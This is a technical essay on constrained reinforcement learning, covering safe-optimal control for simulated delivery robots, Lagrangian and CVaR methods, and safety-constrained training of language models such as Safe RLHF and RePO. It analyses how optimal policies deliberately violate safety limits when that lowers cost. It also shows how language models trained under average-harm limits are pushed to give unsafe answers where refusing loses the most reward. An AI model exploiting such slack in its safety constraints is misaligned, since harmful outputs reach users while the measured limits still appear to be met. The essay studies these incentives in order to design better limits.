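A simpler rule would weight every safe run 1 and every unsafe run 0. But it would create a new incentive to fail, because the controller could remove a poorly scoring run from the average by making it unsafe.

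In the weather example at α = 0.90, acting safely every day still averages 3.8 under the simpler rule. Failing in every storm averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because only the clear days count. The vehicle would still fail in every storm, as in the standard problem.

With adjustable weights, the vehicle can act safely in a storm and give that run a weight of 0. The average is 1.8 whether the vehicle succeeds or fails in storms, so failing no longer raises it. The optimal policies therefore include one that is always safe and one that fails in every storm.

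Schmid and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and propose a second optimisation to find the safest of the tied policies. But as written, it maximises the weighted probability of a safe run, and the runs that need protecting have a weight of 0. In their one-step example, always making the attempt succeeds 50% of the time and tossing a coin first succeeds 25%, but the weighted probability is 25% for both. Maximising the unweighted probability among the tied policies would distinguish the two.

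Longer simulations showed no measurable ties. From almost any position, a lucky series of disturbances could still bring the robot to its target at low cost, so one action ranks above another. The top-ranked action may not be the safe one. Suppose the unsafe action in the weather example succeeds in 5% of storms instead of never, and still costs 1 unit. These rare successes cost less than deliveries on clear days, so counting them lowers the weighted average from 1.8 to 1.795. The best policy now takes the unsafe action in every storm and fails in 95% of them, even though another available action is certain to succeed.

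More generally, whenever a policy succeeds more often than α requires, the weights keep only the lowest-cost successes. Conditional value-at-risk, which cautious designers often use, averages over a stated worst fraction of cases. Safe-optimal control does roughly the opposite by ignoring high-cost runs. Schmid and colleagues plan to study the connection between the two.

### Results on four floor plans

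The table gives average operating costs for both formulations, with policies computed by dynamic programming and α = 0.6.

| Floor plan | All runs: standard | All runs: safe-optimal | Unsafe runs: standard | Unsafe runs: safe-optimal | Safe runs: standard | Safe runs: safe-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 12.53 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 9.46 | 11.39 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
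| Zigzag | 8.47 | 10.16 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 5.93 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The clearest change is in the unsafe runs, where the average operating cost rises from below 1 to between 4 and 7, which means the robots now travel much of the way before they fail. Schmid and colleagues report that the new policies fail only as a side effect of risky manoeuvres close to obstacles.

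The cost of safe runs falls on every floor plan, by 24% on Balls, 12% on Simple-Slit, 5% on Zigzag and 1% on Simple. The reduction probably depends on how much a robot can gain by passing close to an obstacle. Simple-Slit has the same kind of risky shortcut as the earlier slit simulation, and taking it lowers the cost by about 2 units. The reduction on Simple is 0.15 units, too small to mean much. The averages in the table imply that 56% to 62% of runs were safe, depending on the floor plan and the method, so the methods being compared weren't exactly equally safe.

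Average battery use over all runs rises by 27% on Simple, about 20% on Simple-Slit and Zigzag, and 1% on Balls. This has to happen if the standard policy is optimal for its own problem, because no other policy can meet the same limit with lower average battery use. The new policy is therefore worse for anyone who also counts the battery use of failed runs.

### Idle robots and crashed robots

Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of failure. Safe-optimal control suits Schmid and colleagues' airline because it no longer counts the fuel saved by a crash. But if a delivery company has to recharge robots that return without delivering, failed runs have a real cost, and the standard problem is closer to what the company wants.

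The delivery simulations also count a robot that never leaves and a robot that hits an obstacle as the same kind of failure. Under the standard policy, most failures are robots sitting near the start. Under safe-optimal control, roughly 400 runs in every 1,000 are still unsafe, but they now fail during risky manoeuvres. The paper doesn't report collisions and late arrivals separately. If most of these failures are collisions, as its description suggests, safe-optimal control replaces a few hundred idle robots with a few hundred crashed ones, which most people would consider worse. A designer could avoid this by setting separate limits on collisions and missed deliveries, each of which would need its own penalty.

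Safe-optimal control also makes the robot less careful when it has already used a lot of battery. Suppose λ is 20 and the robot can finish by a safe route, which uses 1.5 units of battery and succeeds 95% of the time, or by a risky route, which uses 0.5 units and succeeds half the time. At the start of a run, the safe route has an expected value of 0.95 × 18.5 = 17.6 and the risky route has one of 0.5 × 19.5 = 9.75, so the robot takes the safe route. After the robot has used 18 units, the expected values are 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48 for the safe route and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the risky one, so it takes the risky route.

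The standard policy would choose the safe route in both cases, because battery already used doesn't affect its choice. So although safe-optimal control removes the advantage of failing with little battery used, it creates a new case where the robot deliberately takes a large risk. The averages don't show how often this happens in the four simulations. It would matter most in runs where bad luck has already used a lot of battery, and a human supervisor would probably want more care in those runs.

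For a task where failure is catastrophic, safe-optimal control has one advantage over the standard formulation, which is that the savings from failed runs don't influence the decision. It still permits collisions as often as α allows, so if a collision is much worse than an expensive delivery, the designer still has to raise α.

### What small simulations leave out

The safety levels in these examples are low. With α = 0.6, the standard policy can abandon up to 40% of runs, and nobody would operate a real robot that way if failure were serious. At α = 0.99 it could abandon at most 1%, so the average saving would usually be much smaller. Schmid and colleagues didn't test the four floor plans at levels that high.

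However, a strict limit doesn't guarantee a sensible penalty for failure. Ono and colleagues planned a simulated Mars landing on real terrain data, aiming to minimise the distance the rover would have to drive afterwards. With a 1% limit on the probability of a failed landing, λ was about 725 metres, so a further percentage point of risk counted the same as about 7 metres of driving. That seems far too little when a spacecraft is at stake. When the limit was 0.1%, the best target moved to ground with fewer obstacles, and the expected drive rose from 638 to 645 metres.

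The landing problem had four million states at each stage, so large grids are possible. But it had only two coordinates and three stages, and the grid for a robot with joints, momentum and several sensors would soon become too large to compute. Schmid and colleagues suggested in 2024 that approximating the values with a small set of standard functions could scale better than a grid, although the result would no longer be exact.

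A coarse grid also weakens the safety guarantee. Schmid and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that the loss of safety from using a grid is at most

number of steps × sensitivity of the dynamics × area of the floor × width of a grid cell.

The sensitivity measures how quickly the probabilities of the next position change as the current position changes. For the delivery robot, the bound on the drop in the probability of staying safe is in the thousands, though a probability can't fall by more than 1. The bound shows that a fine enough grid would work, but it is too loose to be useful for the grid used here. The evidence that the policies come close to 60% safety comes from the simulated runs.

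Those runs simulate gusts with the same disturbance model used to calculate the policies, so they don't show what happens when that model is wrong. In a real building the floor might be slippery or the wheels worn. Such errors would probably affect a policy that passes close to obstacles more than one that keeps its distance, so safe-optimal control could lose more safety than the standard policy, which takes the long route. Schmid and colleagues list tests on real systems as future work. Related research is also still at the simulation stage. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026), which looks for the policy most likely to reach a target without entering forbidden states, tests its method on a simulated quadcopter.

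## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the exact methods, reinforcement learning doesn't need a model of the system or a grid small enough to compute, because the program improves its policy from sampled runs. It usually does this by adjusting a neural network slightly after each batch. This makes it usable for robots with many joints and sensors, but the resulting policy may not be optimal. When a trained policy breaks its safety limit, it can be hard to tell from its behavior whether an optimal policy would also break it or the training failed.

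### Adjusting λ during training

The most common approach is primal-dual training, which alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. For a whole-run limit, the second update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K × (α − V))

where V is the share of recent runs that were safe and K sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while too many runs are unsafe and falls once the policy is safer than it needs to be. If the limit is an average violation of d per run, and the policy's current average is G, then G − d takes the place of α − V.

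This process may never settle, even if the policy adapts perfectly to each new λ. Take the earlier choice between a detour, which costs 17 units and succeeds 95% of the time, and a shortcut, which costs 12 and succeeds 70% of the time. The two tie at λ = 20. With α = 0.9 and K = 10, training goes round in a circle:

| Round | λ | Best route | Successful runs | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.75 | shortcut | 70% | +2.0 |
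| 2 | 21.75 | detour | 95% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 21.25 | detour | 95% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 20.75 | detour | 95% | −0.5 |
| 5 | 20.25 | detour | 95% | −0.5 |
| 6 | 19.75 | shortcut | 70% | +2.0 |

Over rounds 1 to 5, the success rate averages 90% and the operating cost averages 16, exactly what the optimal mixed policy achieves. But no single round's policy achieves both figures. If training stops after round 6, the robot's policy fails in 30% of runs, while stopping a round earlier gives a policy that meets the limit but has an operating cost of 17. A smaller K doesn't help, because λ then moves within a narrower range and training still selects the shortcut in one round out of five.

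Real networks also take time to respond to a change in λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the usual update is what engineers call integral control, which reacts to accumulated past error. λ rises as long as violations exceed the limit, so it peaks just as they fall back to the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary, λ slowly falls, and the violations return. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, λ and the violations oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart. Convergence proofs have dealt with this by making λ change more slowly than the policy, which can mean many rounds of unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

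Their alternative calculates λ from three terms:

λ = max(0, a × excess + b × accumulated excess + c × latest rise)

The excess is G − d, and the designer chooses the constants a, b and c. The first term reacts immediately and disappears as soon as violations return to the limit. The last term responds to rising violations even before they reach the limit. With the usual update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, and adding the first term removed most of these problems. Raising b alone also reduced the oscillations, but at high values of b, λ swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

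*Saute RL* (2022) reports less success with this method, finding no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method even after a lot of tuning. A steadier λ also doesn't change the optimum that training aims for, including any deliberate violations in it.

The scale of the rewards causes another problem that exact solvers don't have. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the right λ ten times larger. Bisection can still find it, but a learner that starts at λ = 0 has to raise λ further. When Stooke and colleagues tested tenfold rewards, λ had not reached its full value by the end of training, so the network had trained with too small a penalty for unsafe behavior. They fixed this by rescaling the safety part of each update to the same size as the reward part. Learning then looked almost the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

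### A learned policy that missed the slit

Schmid and colleagues also trained networks to deliver parcels on their four floor plans, using safe-optimal control. The robot receives the credit λ only at the end of a successful run, so a robot that starts out moving at random would hardly ever receive it. They therefore trained in three stages:

1. The robot starts from random positions all over the floor, with a large λ, and learns to reach the target from anywhere.
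2. It starts from its real starting point and trains until it succeeds more often than α requires.
3. After every training episode, the program estimates the success rate from 1,000 simulated runs and adjusts λ, until the success rate is close to α.

Training took between 91 minutes on Zigzag and 132 minutes on Simple-Slit. The grid method would take about half an hour to try 20 values of λ.

The table compares the two methods at α = 0.6. The shares of safe runs follow from the reported averages.

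| Floor plan | Cost of safe runs: grid | Cost of safe runs: learned | Cost of unsafe runs: grid | Cost of unsafe runs: learned | Safe runs: grid | Safe runs: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 | 6.85 | 7.77 | 61% | 63% |
| Simple-Slit | 14.31 | 16.30 | 6.75 | 11.67 | 61% | 64% |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 | 6.83 | 8.26 | 57% | 63% |
| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 | 4.10 | 5.28 | 62% | 66% |

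On Simple-Slit, the learned policy goes around the obstacle instead of through the slit. Its safe runs have a cost of 16.30, almost the same as the 16.23 of the standard policy, which also goes around. Schmid and colleagues take this as a sign that training stopped at a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. They suspect the order of the training stages is the cause, since the last stage starts from a very safe policy. The geometry probably matters too. Small changes can't turn a route around the obstacle into a route through the slit, because the routes in between hit the obstacle. Strong duality doesn't prevent this, because it is a property of the set of all policies, and training only compares a policy with others very close to it.

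The learned policies were also slightly safer than the grid policies, which may explain part of their extra cost. But on Simple, the learned policy had a lower cost and was also a little safer. The grid method could choose from only 50 sampled combinations of speed and heading, while the network could choose any, so the grid result isn't a lower bound on the cost. The paper gives one set of results per floor plan, and another training run might have found the slit.

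These experiments don't show whether a trained robot would learn to give up on deliveries, because Schmid and colleagues didn't train a network on the standard problem. My guess is that staying at the start is much easier to discover than a narrow slit.

### Robots that stay put for two different reasons

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach a target with a probability of at least p, at the lowest operating cost. When they set p to 0 for a hopping robot with noisy movements, it hardly moved, had a very low operating cost and rarely reached the target. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the target most of the time.

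This is far from the optimum of the standard problem, where a policy with p = 0.1 could abandon up to nine runs in ten. The difference comes largely from how Pan and colleagues set up the problem. Their limit applies from every state where a success rate of p is achievable, not just from the start. This is similar to giving the vehicle separate limits for storms and clear days. In states where that rate is not achievable, their objective is to maximise the chance of success regardless of operating cost. A standard optimal policy does nearly the opposite and abandons the run when success becomes unlikely.

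Their training method also avoids reducing safety to lower operating cost. When the update that lowers operating cost conflicts with the update that raises the chance of success, the algorithm removes the part of each that works against the other. An ordinary Lagrangian method would reduce safety to the required level if that lowered operating cost. With this method, the robots succeeded in 78% to 94% of runs when p was only 0.5. The method gives up some potential savings, which most designers would probably accept.

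The theory behind the method is weaker than the results might suggest. Pan and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of a substitute objective, not to the optimum of the original problem. They need the substitute because their learning rule discounts the future, so a run that reaches the target after T steps counts as only γᵀ of a success, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a policy that always succeeds would appear to succeed 37% of the time. They correct for this by dividing by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The corrected estimate is more accurate but no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success.

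They also warn that when the learning signal is too weak, an agent that minimises operating cost may stay near its starting point. An idle robot therefore doesn't prove deliberate violation. To distinguish deliberate violation from failed training, a designer can calculate operating cost minus λ times success rate for the idle robot and for any policy known to complete the task. Suppose a known policy costs 16 units and succeeds 95% of the time. At λ = 25, its total is 16 − 23.75 = −7.75, lower than the idle robot's 0, so the training has failed. At λ = 15, its total is 1.75, so staying idle is better.

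### What the policy can remember

A trained network may also miss the optimum because it lacks the necessary information. *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example. Half of all runs pass through an unsafe state by chance. All runs then arrive at the same state, where the controller can go either to the goal, which earns nothing, or to an unsafe state, which earns 1. At least 40% of runs must reach the goal without a violation.

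A controller with memory takes the reward in every run that is already unsafe. In the runs that are still safe, it goes to the goal with probability 0.8 and takes the reward otherwise. Exactly 40% of runs succeed, and the average reward is 0.6. Of this, 0.5 comes from runs that were already unsafe and 0.1 from safe runs in which the controller takes the reward instead of going to the goal.

A controller that sees only the present state can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to go to the goal with probability 0.8 in both. Its average reward is 0.2. (The paper prints 0.1, but its own probabilities give 0.2.) Memory triples the reward, but both controllers deliberately make one in ten runs unsafe. Leaving out the memory bit therefore doesn't prevent deliberate violations. It only makes the controller more careful in runs that can no longer count as safe.

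To abandon a fixed share of long runs by staying at the start, however, the network needs to know the time or remember a coin toss, as in the example from Omidi and colleagues. It must also be able to choose between two very different actions. A network that outputs a single speed plus a little noise can't choose randomly between standing still and driving at full speed without often driving at half speed. Shen and colleagues suggest networks that output two candidate actions and the probability of choosing each. If the network can't choose randomly between staying and driving, it may end up always attempting the delivery or never attempting it.

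Ni and Kamgarpour do give the controller a memory variable, which records whether the run has failed, succeeded or is still undecided. They then train it to maximise

expected reward + η × log(V − α)

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as V approaches α, so the policy never gets quite that far. In effect, the price on safety is η/(V − α) instead of a separately adjusted λ. With η = 1, the price is 20 when the policy is five percentage points above the limit and 100 when it is one point above.

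The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy tried during training meets the limit and the final policy comes close to the best possible reward. The proof assumes that training starts from a safe policy and explores enough, and that the network is flexible enough to represent good policies. The number of runs needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the runs by about a million. The paper contains no experiments, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a real robot.

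If the method works as promised, it brings the policy close to an optimum that includes deliberate failures. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge this and suggest counting the reward only in runs that succeed. This simple fix should work better for rewards than for operating costs. If rewards are never negative, failing on purpose can't raise the total, because the reward from a failed run no longer counts. With operating costs, failure would erase the costs already incurred, which is why Schmid and colleagues needed adjustable weights. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open how much memory the modified problem would require.

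The logarithm is also undefined once V falls below α, which can easily happen when the success rate is a noisy estimate. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* uses a smoothed version that still pushes a policy back after it breaks the limit. According to its abstract, existing methods often train unstably and produce overly conservative policies.

### Why average violation hides deliberate violation

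In the Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues used, a robot has 1,000 steps to reach one goal after another. Touching a hazard counts as a violation but doesn't necessarily slow the robot down. The researchers compared methods mainly by average reward and average violation, and added up how far the average violation exceeded the limit during training. With a limit of 50, a robot that spends 50 steps in hazards in every run meets the limit exactly, and so does one that spends all 1,000 steps in hazards in one run out of twenty and avoids them in the rest.

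The average violation also can't show whether a robot drifted into a hazard or cut through it to save time. The optimal policy cuts through whenever the time saved is worth the penalty, so a benchmark that ranks methods by reward at a given average violation favours methods that are good at choosing when to cut through.

Discounting can make the average even less informative. Shen and colleagues prove that a limit on discounted expected violation can guarantee safety over the next T steps if T is short enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Outside those conditions, late violations add little to the discounted total. With a factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at step 50 has a weight of 0.61, so a limit of 0.1 would allow one such step in about 16% of runs. At step 500, the weight is below 0.01. Stooke and colleagues avoid this problem by using undiscounted totals.

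Reporting the spread over runs is helpful, and *Saute RL* does this for a simulated car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards, using data collected during training. The last two columns give the violation levels that 90% and 99% of runs stay within.

| Method | Average reward | Average violation | 90% of runs stay within | 99% of runs stay within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
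| Ordinary Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Stooke and colleagues' method | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Safety budget | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Stooke and colleagues' method has a lower average violation than the ordinary Lagrangian method, but its worst runs have larger violations. The safety budget has the lowest average by far. Since at least 99% of its runs had no violation, the remaining runs must have an average violation of at least 22.

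Even so, the spread shows only how violations are distributed across runs, not what caused them. Comparing battery use in failed and successful runs is more informative. In the simulations by Schmid and colleagues, a failed run under the standard policy used only 4% to 8% as much battery as a successful one. Under safe-optimal control, the figure was 42% to 58% for the grid policies and 51% to 72% for the learned ones. The low figure under the standard policy suggests that the robot is giving up, but a robot that crashes by accident on its second step would also use little battery.

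In a simulator, the designer can also return to the moment just before a violation and run the safest known policy from there. If that policy finishes safely 95% of the time, bad luck is a poor explanation for the violation. After a violation, a robot that had been trying to stay safe would probably leave the forbidden area and continue the task, rather than stop where it is to save battery.

Pan and colleagues report success rates and operating costs but don't give separate costs for failed and successful runs. For a method with a low success rate, a low average cost could result from efficient routes or from many runs that made little progress.

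### Limits on the worst runs

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes account of how bad the worst runs are. If Z is the total violation in a run and β is the worst fraction of runs that the designer cares about, then

CVaR(Z) = minimum over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)] / β }

The best z is the level that separates the worst runs from the others, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst runs exceed it. The limit is CVaR(Z) ≤ d. Training can adjust z along with the policy and λ. Pan and colleagues cite 2015 work by Chow and colleagues as an example of this approach in reinforcement learning.

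The earlier robot spends ten steps on a forbidden strip in 5% of runs, so its worst 5% of runs average ten unsafe steps. A limit on this average, or CVaR, favors leaving the strip sooner, much like Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected losses.

However, a CVaR limit does not prevent deliberate violation if every unsafe run counts the same. Let Z be 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. If the probability of an unsafe run is below β, CVaR is that probability divided by β. Suppose a vehicle fails in every storm, and storms occur on 10% of trips. The average of Z over the worst 20% of trips is then 0.5. A CVaR limit of 0.5 at β = 20% is equivalent to requiring that at least 90% of trips be safe (α = 0.90), so the vehicle meets the limit even though it fails in every storm.

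Similarly, if violations vary in size but fewer than a fraction β of runs contain any, then z is 0 and CVaR equals the average violation divided by β. Limiting CVaR then has the same effect as setting a stricter limit on the average. The two kinds of limit differ only when violations are more common than that.

In the *Saute RL* comparison, the CVaR method had an average violation of 1.02, compared with 16.65 for the ordinary Lagrangian method, and its average reward was about 7% lower. The CVaR method focused on the worst 1% of runs, which makes learning harder. A batch of 1,000 runs contains only ten of them, so the estimate can change a lot from one batch to the next.

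### A safety budget for every run

A stricter approach gives each run a fixed allowance B for violations and adds the remaining allowance to the state:

z₀ = B

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − (violation at step k)

The limit requires z to stay at or above zero with probability one. *Saute RL* trains policies for limits of this kind by enlarging the state.

With a budget for each run, a safe run can't make up for an unsafe one. A vehicle that succeeds on every clear day isn't allowed extra failures in storms. The policy may still use its allowance on purpose, like the agent that goes left exactly five times in every run, but the designer has at least decided how much damage to allow in each run.

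If unbounded disturbances make certainty impossible, training has to use a large but finite penalty when the budget runs out. If the penalty applies once per run, this restores the old objective, with the penalty in place of λ, and the policy will exceed the budget whenever doing so saves enough. If the penalty applies at every step after the budget runs out, the policy can reduce the total penalty by waiting until near the end to exceed the budget, like the controller of the simulated fishery. If the penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out, the robot then gains nothing by finishing the task or avoiding further damage.

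In the car test in *Saute RL*, the safety-budget method had almost no violations and earned only about 3% less reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method. But in tests by Pan and colleagues in 2026, both the safety-budget method and a CVaR method were so cautious that they performed poorly, with extremely low success rates in some cases. Methods that set limits on averages did much better.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Pan and colleagues limited the robots' operating cost as well as their contact with unsafe areas, and set the cost limit at their own method's average. Keeping every run, or even the worst runs, below another method's average is much harder than matching it on average. A robot also uses some energy at every step, so it can't stay within that budget just by avoiding a few places. Pan and colleagues say that strict limits work well for avoiding unsafe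 regions, where only a few states use up the budget.

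## Constrained training of language models and agents

Developers can put a language model under a safety limit much as they would a robot. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model is the policy that picks it. A run starts from the prompt and ends when the response is finished. For an agent that uses tools, the run is the whole episode, including what the tools return.

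Two other models usually provide the scores. A reward model rates how helpful a response is, and a harm model, which most papers call a cost model, rates how harmful it is. The helpfulness lost by acting safely corresponds to the robot's extra battery use.

Once a language model has received a prompt, the only randomness in a single response comes from how the model samples tokens, because adding a given token always produces the same longer text. The prompt also varies by chance, but it resembles the weather in the earlier example because the model sees it before choosing. An unsafe answer therefore always comes from the probabilities that training gave the model, whereas a robot may hit an obstacle because of a gust of wind.

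### Safe RLHF and its successors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

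Their harm model gives a score C that is above zero for responses it considers harmful and below zero for the others. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here R is the helpfulness score, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. They then used primal-dual training.

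Safe RLHF limits the average harm score. A response that the harm model rates as extremely safe gets a very negative score, which can offset the scores of harmful responses elsewhere. By contrast, a safe run of the delivery robot counts the same whether it misses the obstacle by a centimetre or a metre. A limit on the average score doesn't determine the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues describe d as a control on that probability.

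Alpaca-7B, a small open model, went through three rounds of constrained training, with prompts from deliberate attacks on the model added from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the final λ has the same optimum. The advantage therefore probably comes from how training reaches that optimum, unless the right penalty fell between the values they tried.

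Several successors keep a limit on average harm but solve the problem differently. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) build on a method that learns directly from preference pairs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

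### A softer price rule

Most of these methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before reinforcement learning. This keeps the text fluent and makes errors in the scores harder to exploit. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, where π and π_ref are the probabilities of a response under the model being trained and the reference model.

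For a single prompt and a given λ, training then looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

sum over responses y of π(y) × [R(y) − λC(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This requires the expression in square brackets to be the same for every response, which gives

π(y) = constant × π_ref(y) × exp((R(y) − λC(y))/β)

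Now compare an unsafe response u with a safe response s to the same prompt. The constant cancels:

π(u)/π(s) = π_ref(u)/π_ref(s) × exp((ΔR − λΔC)/β)

ΔR is the extra reward for the unsafe response, and ΔC is its extra harm. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would choose the unsafe response whenever ΔR exceeded λΔC. With the penalty, training makes the unsafe response more likely than before if ΔR exceeds λΔC, and less likely if ΔR is smaller than λΔC.

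The table uses λΔC = 1.5 and β = 0.5, so the threshold is at a reward advantage of 1.5. The last column assumes the reference model gives the unsafe response 10% of the time and the safe one otherwise.

| Reward advantage of the unsafe response | Odds multiplied by | Unsafe responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |

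The penalty also makes mixed policies unnecessary. Each λ now has a single best policy, whose average harm changes smoothly with λ, so reaching an intermediate level of harm doesn't require choosing between two policies at random before the run. The policy instead randomizes its response to each prompt.

The formula gives the exact optimum under fairly strong assumptions. The model must be able to set its probabilities for each prompt independently, but a real network that learns to refuse one request will probably refuse similar ones. Training must use the raw scores, with the same λ and β for every prompt. The reference model must give both responses a nonzero probability, because multiplying zero by a large number still gives zero.

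A larger β keeps the model closer to its old, less safe behaviour, so λ has to rise to meet the same limit. Raising β therefore does not remove the price rule. Suppose the safe answer loses no reward on half the prompts and 2 units on the others. The reference model answers unsafely half the time on both kinds of prompt, each unsafe answer does one unit of harm, and the limit allows 10% unsafe answers overall.

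| β | λ needed | Unsafe answers when safety loses nothing | Unsafe answers when safety loses 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.8% | 14.2% |

Even at β = 2, unsafe answers are more than twice as common to prompts where the safe answer earns less reward. The designer has also accepted more unsafe answers to prompts where the safe answer was just as helpful.

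Published values of β can understate the penalty applied in training. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, follow Dai and colleagues in subtracting the penalty from the helpfulness score and adding it to the harm score. Since λ multiplies the harm score, the penalty's effective coefficient is (1 + λ)β. When they trained a model with Safe RLHF, they set β to 0.05 and let λ vary from 1 to 80, so the effective coefficient could range from 0.1 to about 4.

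### Which prompts should get unsafe answers

When the safety limit applies to the average over prompts, the same λ applies to every prompt. Unsafe answers should therefore concentrate on prompts where answering safely reduces reward the most. These are likely to include requests for help with a murder, since a refusal loses nearly all the helpfulness. The most helpful answer to a question about removing a stain is probably safe anyway, so an unsafe answer is unlikely there.

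Simply counting unsafe answers wouldn't be a good test of this. The original model may already have been worse on some prompts, and detailed answers to dangerous questions tend to be both more helpful and more harmful. If ΔC rises fast enough along with ΔR, unsafe answers could even be rarer where safety loses more reward. A better test compares the odds on each prompt before and after training:

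log(odds after / odds before) = (ΔR − λΔC)/β

Among prompts with similar extra harm, plotting the left side against ΔR should give a straight line with slope 1/β. A higher λ lowers the line without changing its slope. A model trained only for helpfulness (λ = 0) would have the same slope, so finding this pattern would show that the limit failed to remove an existing incentive, not that the limit created it. Setting a separate limit for each prompt would flatten the line, because prompts with higher ΔR would need a higher λ.

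### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues looked at unsafe responses individually and found a problem they call "safety compensation". In their simplest example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful.

They showed the same thing in training. On one set of prompts, the starting model's average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF didn't make it safer. We would expect this from the rule for updating λ, which raises λ only when the average harm score is above the limit.

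Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) instead replaces each response's score C with max(C, 0). Safe responses then score zero and can't offset unsafe ones, so the average is zero only if every response is safe. The penalty λ rises with each violation until it reaches a maximum, and it never falls.

RePO was compared with Safe RLHF and the stepwise method on two small models. In the table, a response counts as unsafe if its harm score is above zero.

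| Starting model | Training method | Average harm score | Unsafe responses | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 56.0% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | stepwise | −8.32 | 19.3% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 58.4% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | stepwise | 4.12 | 46.3% | +2.90 |
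| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model is well within the limit on average, but nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe, which a limit on the average allows.

It is less clear that RePO's advantage comes from preventing offsets. In the table, the share of unsafe responses closely tracks the average score. RePO on Llama and Safe RLHF on Alpaca have nearly the same average, about −12.5, and similar shares of unsafe responses, 8.5% and 9.4%. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but a stricter limit on the average might have achieved much of the same improvement. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(C, 0) step alone, but on Llama they also trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

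RePO also puts only a finite penalty on harm. Its penalty multiplier λ was capped at 15 for Alpaca, so a response with a harm score of 0.1 incurs a penalty of at most 1.5. Training can still favour that response if its reward advantage is larger than the penalty. Mildly harmful answers that are much more helpful than a refusal should therefore be the last to disappear.

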